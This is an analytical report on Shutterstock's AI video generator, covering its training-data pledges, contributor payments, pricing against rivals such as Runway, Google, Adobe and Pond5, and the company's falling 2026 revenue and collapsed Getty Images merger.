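In November 2023, as part of its TRUST framework, Shutterstock said it trained its own models "only on properly licensed content" and required its AI partners "to uphold the same standard". As worded, the pledge seems to cover Runway and Google, which are AI partners in any ordinary sense.

Runway would have broken that standard if it trained on the videos in the leaked spreadsheet without permission. Shutterstock's data deal wouldn't change that, because a developer can license some clips and scrape others. Google is harder to judge because Shutterstock never defined "properly licensed". If a clause in YouTube's terms counts as a proper licence, Veo may meet the standard. Most photographers would probably expect the phrase to mean that someone had asked their permission, or at least paid them.

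Black Forest Labs, another data customer, has a similar problem. PayAuthors' *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs* (2026) reports that the music company sued on 20 October 2026, alleging that Black Forest Labs trained video models on copies of 236 recordings and songs ripped from streaming services. Shutterstock has not disclosed whether its video tool includes Black Forest Labs' models.

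In 2023 Shutterstock's image generator ran on technology from partners that had licensed its data, and the pledge may have covered only those arrangements. Even then, the library was apparently not the only source. Shutterstock told VentureBeat that the generator's training assets were "ethically-sourced" and "including from Shutterstock", so a good deal of the material could have come from elsewhere.

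Shutterstock does not appear to have withdrawn the pledge or repeated it for video. It has not published an audit of any partner or explained how it would check its partners. The pledge is best read as a 2023 policy statement that Shutterstock has not shown to hold for the models it now resells. A customer who cares about this, perhaps because the client is a film union or a photographers' charity, should ask for a written answer about each model.

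### What contributors earn from training data

Shutterstock (2022) announced the Contributor Fund with its expanded OpenAI partnership. The fund pays everyone whose work is in a dataset because, as CQUniversity's *Is there a way to pay content creators* explains, there is no meaningful way to trace a model's output back to individual training images.

Shutterstock says contributors earn an average of 20 percent of its data-licensing revenue, split in proportion to how much of their content and metadata is in each dataset. Roughly:

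payment = 0.20 × R × (v / V)

Here R is what the developer pays, v is the number of the contributor's items in the dataset, and V is the total number of items. Suppose a developer pays $5 million for 100 million photographs. The contributors' share is $1 million, or one cent per photograph, and someone with 2,000 photographs in the dataset gets $20. Shutterstock can sell the same photographs to another developer the next month, so the income can recur. Under this formula, a contributor's share depends on the number of items, regardless of their quality or difficulty. A thousand similar pictures of tomatoes would earn ten times as much as a hundred pictures of Arctic foxes. Shutterstock doesn't explain how it weighs a video against a still, which matters for contributors whose footage trains video models.

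The best-known payment figures come from Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer. According to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million From its AI* (2023), he found a median payment of $0.0069 per image. He multiplied this by the 615 million images then in the library to estimate a total of about $4.24 million. At that rate, 2,000 images would have earned $13.80. The total is a rough guess, since a median can be far from the average and some images may not have been in any dataset. If the estimate is right and the contributors' share was 20 percent, Shutterstock would have taken in about $21 million from the underlying deals.

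Shutterstock has never published its own total for the fund. In July 2023 it said only that it had paid "hundreds of thousands of artists" and expected to pay millions more. *Turn your creativity into income*, a Shutterstock page for contributors, puts all payments since 2003 at more than $1 billion but gives no separate figure for AI training.

Contributors can't easily check what they are paid for. Shutterstock pools the money and pays it out periodically under a single "Contributor Fund" heading, which doesn't identify the buyer or the files. Shutterstock says it keeps an internal record of every item in every dataset. *How much exactly and what for does Shutterstock pay contributors*, a blog post from Xpiks, which makes software for stock photographers, calls the terms "extremely foggy" and complains that contributors will never know how much Shutterstock itself received. This is only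 one company's complaint, but it is fair given the published terms.

### The opt-out

Shutterstock added an opt-out in January 2023, 18 months after it began selling datasets. Until then it relied on a clause in its contributor terms that lets it develop "new features and products". Contributors now have separate settings for images and video, as Shutterstock's *Can I control how my content is licensed?* explains. Opting out affects only future datasets, so it can't remove a photograph from a model already trained on it.

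By November 2023, about 1 percent of contributors had opted out of having their work used for training. Shutterstock gave this figure alongside a statement that it respects their "autonomy and preferences", but it is poor evidence that the other 99 percent approve, because training is on by default and many people with old accounts may never have seen the setting. The figure also counts contributors rather than works, and Shutterstock has not published a newer one.

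Shutterstock now accepts a wider range of material for training. Under its *Photo and Video Quality Requirements*, it can reject a slightly blurred photograph for ordinary sale but still accept it for datasets. It also recruits people to make new material for AI developers, or to label and score existing work. This work may pay some contributors more than a fraction of a cent per image, but Shutterstock doesn't publish rates.

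### Animated photographs and clips made from text

Shutterstock's rules for generated content date from its image tools, and the company has not published a version for video. The table lists the known payments.

| What the customer buys | Who gets the contributors' share | Known rate |
|---|---|---|
| A stock photograph or video | Its contributor | 15 to 40 percent, rising with yearly sales |
| A training dataset | Everyone with work in it | 20 percent on average, split by volume |
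| A library photograph edited with AI | The photographer | The whole royalty on that photograph |
| An AI image made from text | The Contributor Fund | Not published |
| An Unlimited subscription | Contributors whose work the subscriber downloads | 50 percent of net revenue |

If the travel company animates a contributor's photograph of a cabin, the photographer probably earns something. The closest rule is the one for AI edits, where Shutterstock gives the photographer the whole royalty because the result is "largely based on the original image". That reasoning fits an animated photograph fairly well, and Shutterstock's June 2026 promise of royalties on AI-edited work is broad enough to include it.

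Shutterstock has not made clear, in anything it has published, whether a photographer whose picture is turned into a clip is paid for an image or for a video. It has separate royalty levels for the two, and a photographer who sells 300 images a year but no footage would earn 25 percent on an image and 15 percent on a video. If the photograph cost $5 and the finished clip $20, to use invented prices, the photographer would get $1.25 if Shutterstock treated the sale as an image and $3 if it treated it as a video. It is also unclear whether a customer who uses the photograph only as a content reference owes the photographer anything.

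When a clip is made purely from text, there is no photographer to pay. For images, Shutterstock puts part of the proceeds into the Contributor Fund, on the grounds that contributors' work trained the model. That reasoning applies to some extent to Runway's models, since Runway licensed the library. It applies less to Veo, unless Google trained it on Shutterstock's data. If Shutterstock paid into the fund for Veo clips anyway, that would be generous to its contributors, but the YouTube creators whose videos Google used would get nothing from it.

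The Unlimited plans add another difficulty because they combine downloads with AI credits. According to a copy of its payouts page, Shutterstock divides half the net revenue from each subscription among the contributors whose work the subscriber downloaded. If a subscriber spent the month generating clips from text and downloaded nothing from the library, no contributor would qualify for a share under that formula. Shutterstock may have a rule for this case, but the page doesn't include one.

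Photographs by contributors who opted out of training may also reach Runway when customers animate them with a Runway model. Runway's standard terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Runway Terms of Service*, let it train on users' inputs and outputs, and a photograph that a customer animates is an input. Shutterstock sells training data, so it has good reason to negotiate terms that prevent this and may well have done so, but it has not said so publicly.

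### Why Shutterstock refuses AI submissions

Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives ownership and payment as the two reasons for refusing contributors' AI work. The ownership reason applies equally to clips customers make on Shutterstock's own site. Shutterstock can reasonably say that it sells customers permission to use their clips, which doesn't require anyone to own them, but contributors could offer permission on the same basis.

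The payment reason for the ban, that Shutterstock can't pay the artists behind a model it can't identify, was stronger when Shutterstock had only an image generator, whose suppliers had licensed Shutterstock's data. To pay those artists, Shutterstock would also need to know what the model was trained on, and for Runway and Google it either doesn't know or hasn't disclosed it. If the allegations against Runway are true, some of the people whose work was used to train its model have received nothing, which is the outcome the ban is meant to prevent.

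There are better arguments for the ban than the ones Shutterstock gives. For clips made on its own site, Shutterstock can filter prompts, keep a record of each generation and hold its suppliers to a contract, but it can do none of this for a file uploaded by a stranger. The ban also keeps out millions of near-identical pictures that would compete with its photographers' work, a problem Adobe Stock's contributors were already complaining about in 2023.

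## What does a generated clip cost, and what do rivals offer?

Shutterstock's announcements don't include a price for a generated clip. After two free generations, customers presumably pay with prepaid credits, and they may well see the cost on screen before they start. The prices Runway and Google publish for their models provide an estimate of the costs Shutterstock has to cover. Five seconds of video from Runway's Gen-4.5 costs 60 cents, and eight seconds with sound from Google's Veo 3.1 costs $3.20.

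### Shutterstock's credits and subscriptions

Shutterstock has sold its Unlimited subscription worldwide since July, in two versions. Unlimited Images covers more than 83 million pictures, and Unlimited Plus covers more than 100 million items, including video, music and sound effects. Both include monthly AI credits, but Subscription Insider pointed out in *Shutterstock Takes “Unlimited” Content Subscription Worldwide* (2026) that Shutterstock had not announced the prices or the number of credits.

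The best available figures are from May, when the Unlimited plan was still in beta. Tekpon, a software marketplace, listed it in its guide *Shutterstock Pricing Reviews for 2026* at $69 a month paid yearly, $99 a month on a 12-month contract paid monthly, and $199 a month with no contract. The plan came with 100 AI generations a month. It also included footage and music, so Unlimited Plus is its closest successor. Tekpon listed a separate image plan at $15 a month, paid yearly, for 100 generations, or 15 cents a picture, but gave no figure for video.

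A video almost certainly uses more than one of those credits. Runway's *API Pricing & Costs* lists Gen-4.5 at 12 cents a second, so 100 five-second clips would cost $60 at the public rate. That would use up most of a $69 subscription before Shutterstock had paid any contributors. A hundred eight-second clips from Veo 3.1 would cost $320. Shutterstock may have negotiated discounts, but probably not large enough to make a flat rate viable. Envato, another stock company, stopped pricing all AI tasks equally in August 2026. According to its *How are generations counted*, some now use more credits than others.

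Shutterstock also hasn't announced whether customers pay a separate licence fee for video. It promises "commercial licensing" with both Unlimited plans, and Tekpon reports that the image plan includes a standard licence, so ordinary online use probably costs nothing extra. A television commercial may require an extra fee, because stock footage needs an enhanced licence for broadcast. Tekpon lists that upgrade at $370 for a pack of stock clips, far more than generating a clip is likely to cost.

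"Unlimited" applies to library downloads, not AI credits. Even the downloads are limited to 100 a day, and Shutterstock forbids subscribers from stockpiling files for future projects. According to Subscription Insider in July, if the travel company cancels its subscription, it can keep showing a commercial it made with a downloaded photograph but can't use the photograph in a new one. Tekpon reported in May that former subscribers must stop using everything they downloaded, but the later account is more likely to match the current rules. Neither account covers what happens to generated clips after cancellation.

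To switch to Unlimited, existing customers have to cancel their current plan and wait for it to expire. Anyone who ends an annual contract early may owe half of the remaining payments. At Tekpon's prices, that fee would be $318 for a customer with four months left on a $159-a-month footage plan. In May, Shutterstock agreed to pay $35 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, over practices that included cancellation fees.

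### Pond5's VideoAI

Shutterstock also owns Pond5, a stock footage marketplace with its own generator, VideoAI. Pond5's *Bring your imagination to life with VideoAI* is much clearer about how customers pay. They buy credits without a subscription, and each generation uses 100 credits, regardless of model, length or resolution. Credits expire after a year. In March 2026, VideoAI offered Google's Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast, both with sound, and Pond5 advertised only text-to-video.

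A flat rate is easy to budget for, but it makes drafts poor value. On Google's August price list for developers, eight seconds of Veo 3 cost $3.20, while four seconds of Veo 3 Fast at 720p cost 40 cents. A Pond5 customer pays 100 credits for either clip, assuming Pond5 offers both lengths. Unless speed matters, the customer might as well ask for the longest clip at the highest resolution.

Pond5 places no restrictions of its own on how customers use the output, so the travel company could apparently put its cabin clip on television without buying an enhanced licence. But Pond5 makes customers responsible for ensuring that the output "does not infringe on the rights of any third-parties". It refers them to separate VideoAI terms, which could add some protection. From the product description alone, a customer would expect to deal with the photographer's claim without Pond5's help.

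Shutterstock, by contrast, has advertised indemnification for AI-generated content since June. If both tools produced the same clip with the same Google model, the photographer would have an equally strong case against either customer. The difference would be who pays, which for a Shutterstock customer depends on the contract.

### Adobe and Getty Images

Adobe separates its own video model from other companies' models. It says it trained its own, the Firefly Video Model, on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and on works whose copyright has expired. Adobe's *AI Studio*, a guide for Adobe Stock customers, defines "commercially safe" to mean that Adobe had permission or rights to use the training content and indemnifies the output. Shutterstock does not define "commercial-ready" as specifically.

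Adobe tells Adobe Stock customers to read the developer's terms before commercially using a clip from a partner model such as Gen-4.5. It says it cannot verify what the developers trained these models on, or whether a clip contains someone else's intellectual property. Shutterstock presumably can't verify this for Runway's and Google's models either. If Shutterstock agrees in writing to indemnify a clip from Gen-4.5, that is protection Adobe doesn't appear to offer, and it would be the best reason to pay Shutterstock more.

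The price of a Firefly clip depends heavily on its resolution. According to Adobe's *Generative credits FAQ*, updated in November 2026, a second of video uses 100 credits at 1080p, 50 at 720p and 20 at 540p. The Firefly Standard plan includes 2,000 credits a month, enough for four five-second clips at 1080p or 20 at 540p. Adobe's Korean price list, *CREDIT ADD-ON PLANS*, advertises 7,000 credits for ₩39,600 a month as enough for "up to 70 five-second videos", which is based on the 540p rate. At 1080p, the same credits would make 14 videos at about ₩2,800 each, or very roughly $2.

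Adobe's stock plan with ten stock credits costs $29.99 a month, or $39.99 with AI tools. The extra $10 buys unlimited image edits and 4,000 generative credits for "motion edits". If those edits use credits at the ordinary video rate, 4,000 credits would make 16 five-second clips at 720p for about 63 cents each, which is almost exactly what Runway charges for Gen-4.5.

Adobe's rules for animating a library picture are also easier to follow than Shutterstock's. A customer licenses the original once and can use the AI edits in commercial projects. If the customer combines two stock photographs, each needs its own licence. The edits use generative credits, which aren't interchangeable with the stock credits that pay for licences.

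Getty Images has been stricter about training data. In September 2023 it launched an image generator, built with Nvidia and trained only on Getty's own licensed pictures, and offered customers indemnification. Its cheaper brand, iStock, followed with its own generator in January 2024, at $14.99 for 100 prompts with up to $10,000 of legal cover per picture. Both tools made still images. In December 2023 Getty and Runway announced plans for a video model for businesses that would draw on Getty's library, but it is unclear whether this became a product ordinary customers can buy.

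### Services that resell many models

A buyer who mainly wants a choice of models has better options than Shutterstock. Magnific's *AI Video Generator* lists about 40 models and modes, including several versions each of Veo, Kling and Wan. A five-second Gen-4.5 clip uses 1,100 credits, while some Wan 2.2 clips use as few as 80. Subscribers to Magnific's higher plans get unlimited generation on selected models.

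Artlist, which sells stock music and footage, charges by the second. Veo 3.1 at up to 1080p uses 300 or 500 credits a second; the higher rate is presumably for clips with sound. At that rate, an eight-second clip uses 4,000 credits, so a monthly package of 40,000 credits covers ten attempts. Artlist doesn't give refunds for results that a customer dislikes. Adobe usually returns credits when a generation fails for technical reasons, but that wouldn't cover a finished clip with a visual mistake.

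According to Artlist's *Introducing the only AI video generator built for video creators*, its licence covers everything in the company's customised business plan. A business would still need to ask who pays if a photographer complains.

The table compares the services that sell video. Credits have a different value at each company, so the numbers in the price column can't be compared directly.

| Service | Models | Price | Legal promise |
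|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Google, Runway and others | Not announced | Indemnity with human review; limits for video unclear |
| Pond5 VideoAI | Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast | 100 credits per clip | Customer responsible for infringement |
| Adobe Firefly | Adobe's own model | 500 credits for 5 seconds at 1080p | Indemnity |
| Adobe partner models | Veo 3.1, Gen-4.5, Kling 3.0, Ray3 | Varies by model | Customer checks the developer's terms |
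| Magnific | About 40 models and modes | 1,100 credits for 5 seconds of Gen-4.5 | None included in its price list |
| Artlist | Veo, Kling, Seedance and Grok | 2,400 or 4,000 credits for 8 seconds of Veo 3.1 | Artlist licence for the business plan |

### Buying directly from Runway or Google

Developers can buy video by the second. These were Runway's prices in late November 2026 and Google's in August:

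| Model | Runway's price per second | Google's price per second |
|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | $0.12 | Not sold |
| Veo 3.1 with sound | $0.40 | $0.40, or $0.60 at 4K |
| Veo 3.1 Fast with sound | $0.15 | $0.10 at 720p, $0.12 at 1080p |
| Veo 3.1 Lite with sound | Not listed | $0.05 at 720p, $0.08 at 1080p |

Runway charges more than Google for the Fast version of Veo 3.1 but the same for the standard version, so a reseller doesn't necessarily add a markup.

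Google's prices may not last. CostBench's *All Google Veo Plans & Pricing* reports that Google planned to remove Veo 3.1 from its developer service on 22 October 2026 and move customers to Gemini Omni Flash. In October Google charged about 10 cents a second for Omni Flash at 720p, a quarter of the standard Veo price. Runway was still selling Veo 3.1 a month after the planned removal, so Google had evidently not withdrawn the model everywhere.

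People who don't write software can subscribe instead. Runway's *Choose the Right Plan for You* lists subscriptions from $15 a month, which buys 625 credits, enough for 52 seconds of video from Gen-4.5. A five-second clip uses 60 credits, or $1.44 at that price. On the $95 plan, the same clip costs 60 cents. Google offers 50 free credits a day in Flow, its filmmaking tool, according to CostBench. Google's $19.99 subscription covers roughly 50 videos a month from Veo 3 Fast, or about 40 cents each.

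An agency that uses Shutterstock instead gets the generator and the stock library in one place, with a licence for any photograph it animates. It might also get human review of the clip and an indemnity that covers it, which are worth money if its client is nervous. Google Cloud has also promised since 2023 to indemnify business customers for output from certain AI services, so the agency would have to compare the two promises to know whether Shutterstock's is better.

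Shutterstock can also switch models when a supplier retires one, and its customers might notice only that new clips look slightly different. An agency that had built its own software around Veo 3.1 would have to change and test that software.

The main disadvantage is that customers know less about what they are buying. Runway also has a tool, Model Router, that chooses models automatically. Runway charges the chosen model's normal price and reports the model's name and the cost. Shutterstock has not promised to report either for Model Match. Runway's customers can also pay an extra five cents a second to get Gen-4.5 output in ProRes, a high-quality format that professional editors use.

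### The cost of a usable clip

People often reject generated clips, so the price of one attempt can be misleading. A better measure is:

cost per usable clip = c / p

Here c is the cost of one attempt and p is the share of attempts that the customer accepts. If the customer accepts one attempt in four, a usable clip takes four attempts on average and so costs 4c.

Suppose the travel company wants eight seconds of its cabin and buys directly. The prices below are real, but the acceptance rates are assumptions.

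| Model | One attempt | If half are usable | If one in ten is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4.5 | $0.96 | $1.92 | $9.60 |
| Veo 3.1 with sound | $3.20 | $6.40 | $32.00 |

A calm shot of smoke and trees might come close to the first rate, but a clip that has to show the company's own suitcase with a readable label could do worse than the second.

A stock clip from Shutterstock cost between $5.95 and $23.80 by subscription in May, according to Tekpon. The lowest price requires a year's commitment and 20 downloads every month, while the highest is for five clips a month with no contract. Generating a clip with Gen-4.5 is cheaper than buying one at $5.95 if at least 16 percent of attempts are usable. For Veo 3.1, the threshold is 54 percent. At $23.80 a clip, the thresholds fall to 4 percent for Gen-4.5 and 13 percent for Veo 3.1.

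Those prices apply only if the customer uses every download, since unused ones expire. A small company that needs one clip and takes the five-clip plan for a month pays $119 for that clip. Shutterstock also sells packs without a subscription, but the smallest HD pack costs $359 for five clips. Generating clips therefore saves the most money for people who rarely buy footage.

Staff time can cost more than the model. If a designer earning $40 an hour spends three minutes writing and checking each attempt, that adds $2 per attempt. The Gen-4.5 clip then costs $5.92 at the higher acceptance rate and $29.60 at the lower one. Spending 15 minutes searching a library would add $10 to the cost of a stock clip, but the designer can watch the clip before paying for it.

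Some users will need more attempts than the average. With a one-in-ten acceptance rate, there is a 35 percent chance of getting nothing usable in ten attempts and a 12 percent chance of getting nothing usable in 20. For an agency with a deadline, not having a usable clip is a bigger problem than the extra few dollars.

Cheap drafts can reduce the cost. In Runway's draft mode for Seedance 2.5, a five-second preview costs $1 and a finished 1080p version costs another $3.40. Ten previews and one finished clip come to $13.40, compared with $34 for ten attempts at full quality.

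Unlimited Plus subscribers pay nothing extra for another stock clip from the curated collection, but each attempt to generate a clip uses credits. It therefore makes sense for them to search for a clip of a cabin before trying to generate one.

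## Has the launch helped Shutterstock's business?

Shutterstock's results show no sign that the video generator has helped, though its effect could easily be too small to notice. Content revenue was falling before the April launch and has fallen faster since. Shutterstock doesn't appear to have published revenue or usage figures for the tool. In the same months, its merger with Getty Images collapsed and its chief executive and finance chief left, so outsiders can't separate the tool's effect from everything else.

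### Which revenue includes the generator

Shutterstock divides its revenue into two lines. Content is what customers pay to use photographs, footage, music and similar works. Data, Distribution and Services combines several other businesses, including training data for AI developers, advertising on the animated-image platform Giphy and custom production work.

AI generation almost certainly belongs to Content, because customers get it as part of their content subscriptions. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Shutterstock (2025) quoted Paul Hennessy, then chief executive, on adding AI to its "unlimited content products".

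Subscribers pay the same whether or not they use their included credits to make clips, so Shutterstock may have little separate video revenue to report. The tool would help the business mainly by attracting new subscribers or keeping existing ones.

The only published usage figure is Runway's count of 350,000 assets generated with its models on Shutterstock. It predates the full launch, combines images with video and leaves out Google's models. Shutterstock's count of paid downloads is no more useful because the company doesn't say whether it includes generated clips.

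### A record year, then three falling quarters

Shutterstock's revenue rose 6 percent in 2025 to a record $989.9 million (Shutterstock, 2026). Content revenue grew 4 percent to $786.7 million, but only because Envato, a rival it had bought in July 2024, counted for the whole year instead of part of it. Data revenue grew 16 percent to $203.3 million. By the last quarter, revenue from both was falling, and Shutterstock lost $16 million.

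The table shows revenue in millions of dollars. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated as Shutterstock's 2026 revenue plus the decline it reported.

| Quarter | Content | Data, Distribution and Services | Total | Subscribers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 202.9 | 39.7 | 242.6 | 1,079,000 |
| Q2 2025 | 199.8 | 67.2 | 267.0 | 1,073,000 |
| Q3 2025 | 194.4 | 65.7 | 260.1 | 1,060,000 |
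| Q4 2025 | 189.6 | 30.7 | 220.2 | 1,032,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 178.1 | 21.0 | 199.2 | 993,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 165.7 | 56.1 | 221.8 | 951,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 158.1 | 15.8 | 173.9 | 890,000 |

Shutterstock (2026) published its third-quarter results on 5 November. The figures in the last row come from secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing that day. They are consistent with Shutterstock's earlier reports. Subtracting first-half revenue from the summary's nine-month total gives $173.9 million, and the stated declines (33 percent in total revenue, 19 percent in Content and 76 percent in the data line) match the 2025 figures.

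Shutterstock lost $197.8 million in that quarter, nearly all of it because of a $203.3 million goodwill write-down. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. A company writes it down when the business no longer seems worth the price, but the write-down uses no cash. Without it, the loss would have been about $2 million.

Shutterstock also lost $155.9 million in the second quarter, after writing down $173.7 million of goodwill, which it attributed to the company's lower value after the merger collapsed (Shutterstock, 2026). The main causes of the $47.6 million loss in the first quarter were legal costs, a fall in the value of its stake in the Chinese company Meitu, and severance payments. These losses are very little evidence of whether customers like the video generator. Content revenue and subscriber numbers are better evidence, though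 still weak.

Shutterstock isn't running out of money. It ended the third quarter with $110.5 million in cash after repaying $30 million of debt. Without the repayment, its cash would have grown during the quarter, partly because it cut operating expenses by 30 percent from a year earlier.

### Comparing revenue before and after the launch

Shutterstock's Content revenue has fallen faster since the generator launched in April. It was 12 percent lower than a year earlier in the first quarter of 2026, 17 percent lower in the second and 19 percent lower in the third. If the decline had stayed at 12 percent, Shutterstock would have earned about $23 million more from Content over the second and third quarters.

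The generator may not have cost Shutterstock $23 million, because even more customers might have left without it. Measuring its effect would require knowing what Shutterstock would have earned in the same months without the tool, and no such comparison exists.

Shutterstock may have the data for a better test. It gave some customers early access to image-to-video while others waited, so it could compare the two groups' cancellation rates. That would work well if it had picked the early group at random. If the early users volunteered, they were probably keener to begin with and less likely to cancel anyway. Shutterstock hasn't published such a comparison.

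The subscriber count also responds slowly to a new product, because it leaves out people who have been customers for less than three months. Anyone who first subscribed because of the launch on 15 April was still excluded on 30 June, so the second-quarter count of 951,000 doesn't measure whether the tool attracted new subscribers. It could reflect existing customers' decisions to stay.

The September count is the first that could include people who joined for the generator. It was also the worst of the seven, with 61,000 fewer subscribers than in June. But people who joined when Shutterstock opened its Unlimited plans worldwide on 23 July would not have qualified for the count until late October. The year-end count will be a fairer test of those plans, although it won't separate the appeal of AI credits from that of unlimited downloads.

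A modest success would be hard to see in these figures. Shutterstock earned roughly $105 per subscriber in the second quarter. If the generator had kept 10,000 subscribers from leaving, that would have been worth about $1 million, or 0.6 percent of Content revenue. At a hypothetical price of $5 each, Shutterstock would have needed to sell 6.8 million clips separately that quarter to make up for the decline in Content revenue from a year earlier.

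It is reasonably clear that the tool hasn't reversed the decline. Whether it has slowed it is unknown.

### Why fewer people are buying

In each of the three quarters to June 2026, Shutterstock attributed the fall in Content revenue mainly to "weakness in new customer acquisition". This is probably accurate, but it doesn't explain why fewer new customers are signing up.

Another of the company's figures supports it. Shutterstock reports average revenue per customer over the previous twelve months, which makes it possible to work backwards to the number of customers:

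customers = twelve months' revenue / average revenue per customer

Dividing $989.9 million by $281 gives about 3.5 million customers for 2025. For the twelve months to June 2026, the total was about 3.1 million, down 12 percent in half a year. These totals include people who bought something once, which may explain Runway's much higher figure for subscribers.

The weakness also began well before the April launch, so the video generator can't have caused it. In the third quarter of 2023, about two and a half years earlier, Shutterstock reported that revenue from online sales had fallen by 15 percent, again because of weak customer acquisition.

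AI image generators could have caused this, at least in part. They were widely available by 2023, and Shutterstock launched its own that January. But stock libraries also compete with one another and with sites that give photographs away, so the date alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

The kind of customer who is leaving is a better clue. Shutterstock publishes its revenue from subscribers, and the rest of its Content revenue presumably comes from people who buy packs of downloads and businesses with their own contracts. In the second quarter of 2026, subscriber revenue was 8 percent lower than a year earlier. The rest fell 28 percent, from $91.8 million to $65.9 million, and accounted for about three quarters of the decline in Content revenue.

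This is roughly what one would expect if people were switching to AI generators. Somebody who needs one picture of a cabin has to buy a pack or start a subscription at Shutterstock, but can generate one elsewhere for a few cents. A design studio that downloads hundreds of pictures a year has more reason to keep paying. But the remainder also includes large companies, some of which may have put off signing contracts while Shutterstock's merger was pending. Shutterstock doesn't report the two groups separately.

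Revenue per subscriber rose by about 4 percent over the same year, so Shutterstock lost subscribers faster than it lost subscriber revenue. Price cuts therefore don't seem to be the main problem, though that could change as more customers move to the Unlimited plans.

Easier cancellation may also have contributed to the loss of 61,000 subscribers in the third quarter. If Shutterstock has made leaving simpler since its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, some of those subscribers may have wanted to leave long before they did. This is only a guess, because Shutterstock doesn't publish how many customers join and how many cancel.

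### Does AI generation replace stock sales?

Getty Images, Shutterstock's largest traditional rival, is in worse trouble. On 21 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy process that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Law360's *Getty Images Files Ch. 11 Case With More Than $1B Of Debt* reports that most creditors support a plan to bring in $533 million of new investment.

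Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026), mentioned both heavy debt and growing competition from AI-generated imagery. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, lists debt and legal bills first and adds that AI was also eroding Getty's margins. That order seems right, since a company with less debt could have survived a gradual loss of sales. Getty's bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence about how many customers have replaced stock pictures with generated ones.

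Sales figures broken down by subject would be much better evidence. A model can invent a cabin in unnamed mountains, but it can't supply a genuine photograph of last week's match or of a particular hotel. If generators are taking Shutterstock's customers, downloads of generic cabins and smiling office workers should be falling faster than downloads of named places and real events. Shutterstock has these figures but has published only the total, which was 90.9 million paid downloads in the third quarter, 19 percent fewer than a year earlier.

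That fall is a little surprising, because the Unlimited plans remove the cost of each extra download and had been available worldwide for most of the quarter. Customers who had left probably accounted for many of the lost downloads.

Shutterstock's generator could either support stock sales or replace them. If the travel company animates a contributor's photograph, Shutterstock has sold it a use of the library that it might not otherwise have wanted. But if the travel company types a prompt instead of buying footage of a cabin, the generated clip replaces a stock clip.

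Shutterstock's profits won't necessarily suffer if customers generate clips instead of downloading stock footage. At the prices Tekpon listed in May, a stock clip cost a subscriber between $5.95 and $23.80, of which a contributor on the lowest royalty rate would get between 89 cents and $3.57. Five seconds of video from Gen-4.5 costs 60 cents at Runway's public price. A customer satisfied with the first attempt could cost Shutterstock less than one who downloads footage, but one who makes ten attempts would cost it $6. Either way, contributors lose the royalty, though they may get something from the Contributor Fund.

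The greater danger for Shutterstock is that customers will generate their clips elsewhere. They can already go directly to Runway or Google, so offering a generator is sensible even if it takes some sales from the library. Competition from AI probably explains a substantial part of Shutterstock's decline, given who is leaving and how long the decline has lasted, but no published figure establishes how much.

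### The data deals

Shutterstock's total revenue fell 33 percent, or $86.2 million, in the third quarter, which makes its content business look worse than it is. About $50 million of the decline came from Data, Distribution and Services, which almost certainly doesn't include the video generator.

Shutterstock warns that revenue from data can vary between quarters depending on when it delivers the licensed material, and it has varied widely. Data deals brought in $45.5 million in the third quarter of 2023, compared with $1.5 million a year earlier. In 2026, revenue for the whole line went from $21.0 million to $56.1 million and then $15.8 million.

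Timing is a less convincing explanation over a longer period. In the first nine months of 2026 the line brought in $92.9 million, 46 percent less than in the same months of 2025. Late deliveries could still account for this if several big contracts slipped into the winter. In April, Hennessy described a "robust pipeline of major opportunities" for data, but little of it seems to have become revenue by September. AI developers may have bought most of the stock pictures they need, or may be spending on other kinds of data. Results for the next two or three quarters should help distinguish a delay from a lasting decline.

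### How the Getty merger ended

Shutterstock launched the video generator while it was waiting to merge with Getty Images. The two companies had announced the $3.7 billion deal on 7 January 2025, and Shutterstock's shareholders approved it that June. The US Department of Justice finished its review in February 2026 without imposing conditions.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was less satisfied. In its interim report, also in February, it didn't expect the merger to harm competition in the global market for stock content, but it was worried about editorial content in the UK, meaning the news, sport and celebrity pictures that publishers use. Getty offered a remedy, but on 16 April, the day after Shutterstock launched the generator, the CMA said the offer was unlikely to solve the problem. It suggested selling three Shutterstock businesses, Rex Features, Backgrid and Splash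 News, would probably be enough.

Shutterstock's editorial business was small. It brought in $32.7 million worldwide in 2025, about 3 percent of the company's total revenue, and only $10.6 million came from UK customers.

Getty nevertheless refused to go ahead on those terms. *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (Ray, 2026) reported on 30 June that the CMA had required the sale of Shutterstock's editorial business and that Getty's board had voted unanimously against it. The board planned to terminate the agreement on 6 July unless another solution emerged. None did, and Getty ended the merger in July, according to Everything-PR's *Getty Shutterstock Merger Ends After UK CMA Condition* (2026).

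It is odd for a $3.7 billion deal to fail over a business with $32.7 million in revenue. Getty may have valued the editorial collection far more highly than its sales suggest. Getty was also less than four months from bankruptcy, so it may have had other reasons not to complete an expensive merger, though this is speculation.

Shutterstock's shares fell by 30 percent to $9.81 in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement. At that price the company was worth about $360 million, a little over a third of its 2025 revenue. Shutterstock had also spent $34.9 million on professional fees for the merger in 2025, including $7.3 million in the fourth quarter, and more in 2026.

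### New leaders and an unfinished review

Hennessy left on 13 July. Shutterstock's *Paul Hennessy to Step Down as Chief Executive Officer and Board Member* (2026) named Rik Powell, the finance chief, as interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one. Powell kept his existing job. The board planned to hire an adviser to help form a new strategy.

A week later the board suspended the quarterly dividend, which had cost $13.2 million in the second quarter, to reduce debt and keep more cash. Shutterstock also announced that its chief accounting officer, Steven Ciardiello, would leave in August, and said he wasn't resigning over any disagreement with the company. Its shares fell another 24.9 percent on 23 July, according to StockStory's *Why Shutterstock (SSTK) Shares Are Plunging Today* (2026). Shutterstock opened the Unlimited plans, its main attempt to win back subscribers,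 to customers worldwide the same day, but its finances attracted more attention.

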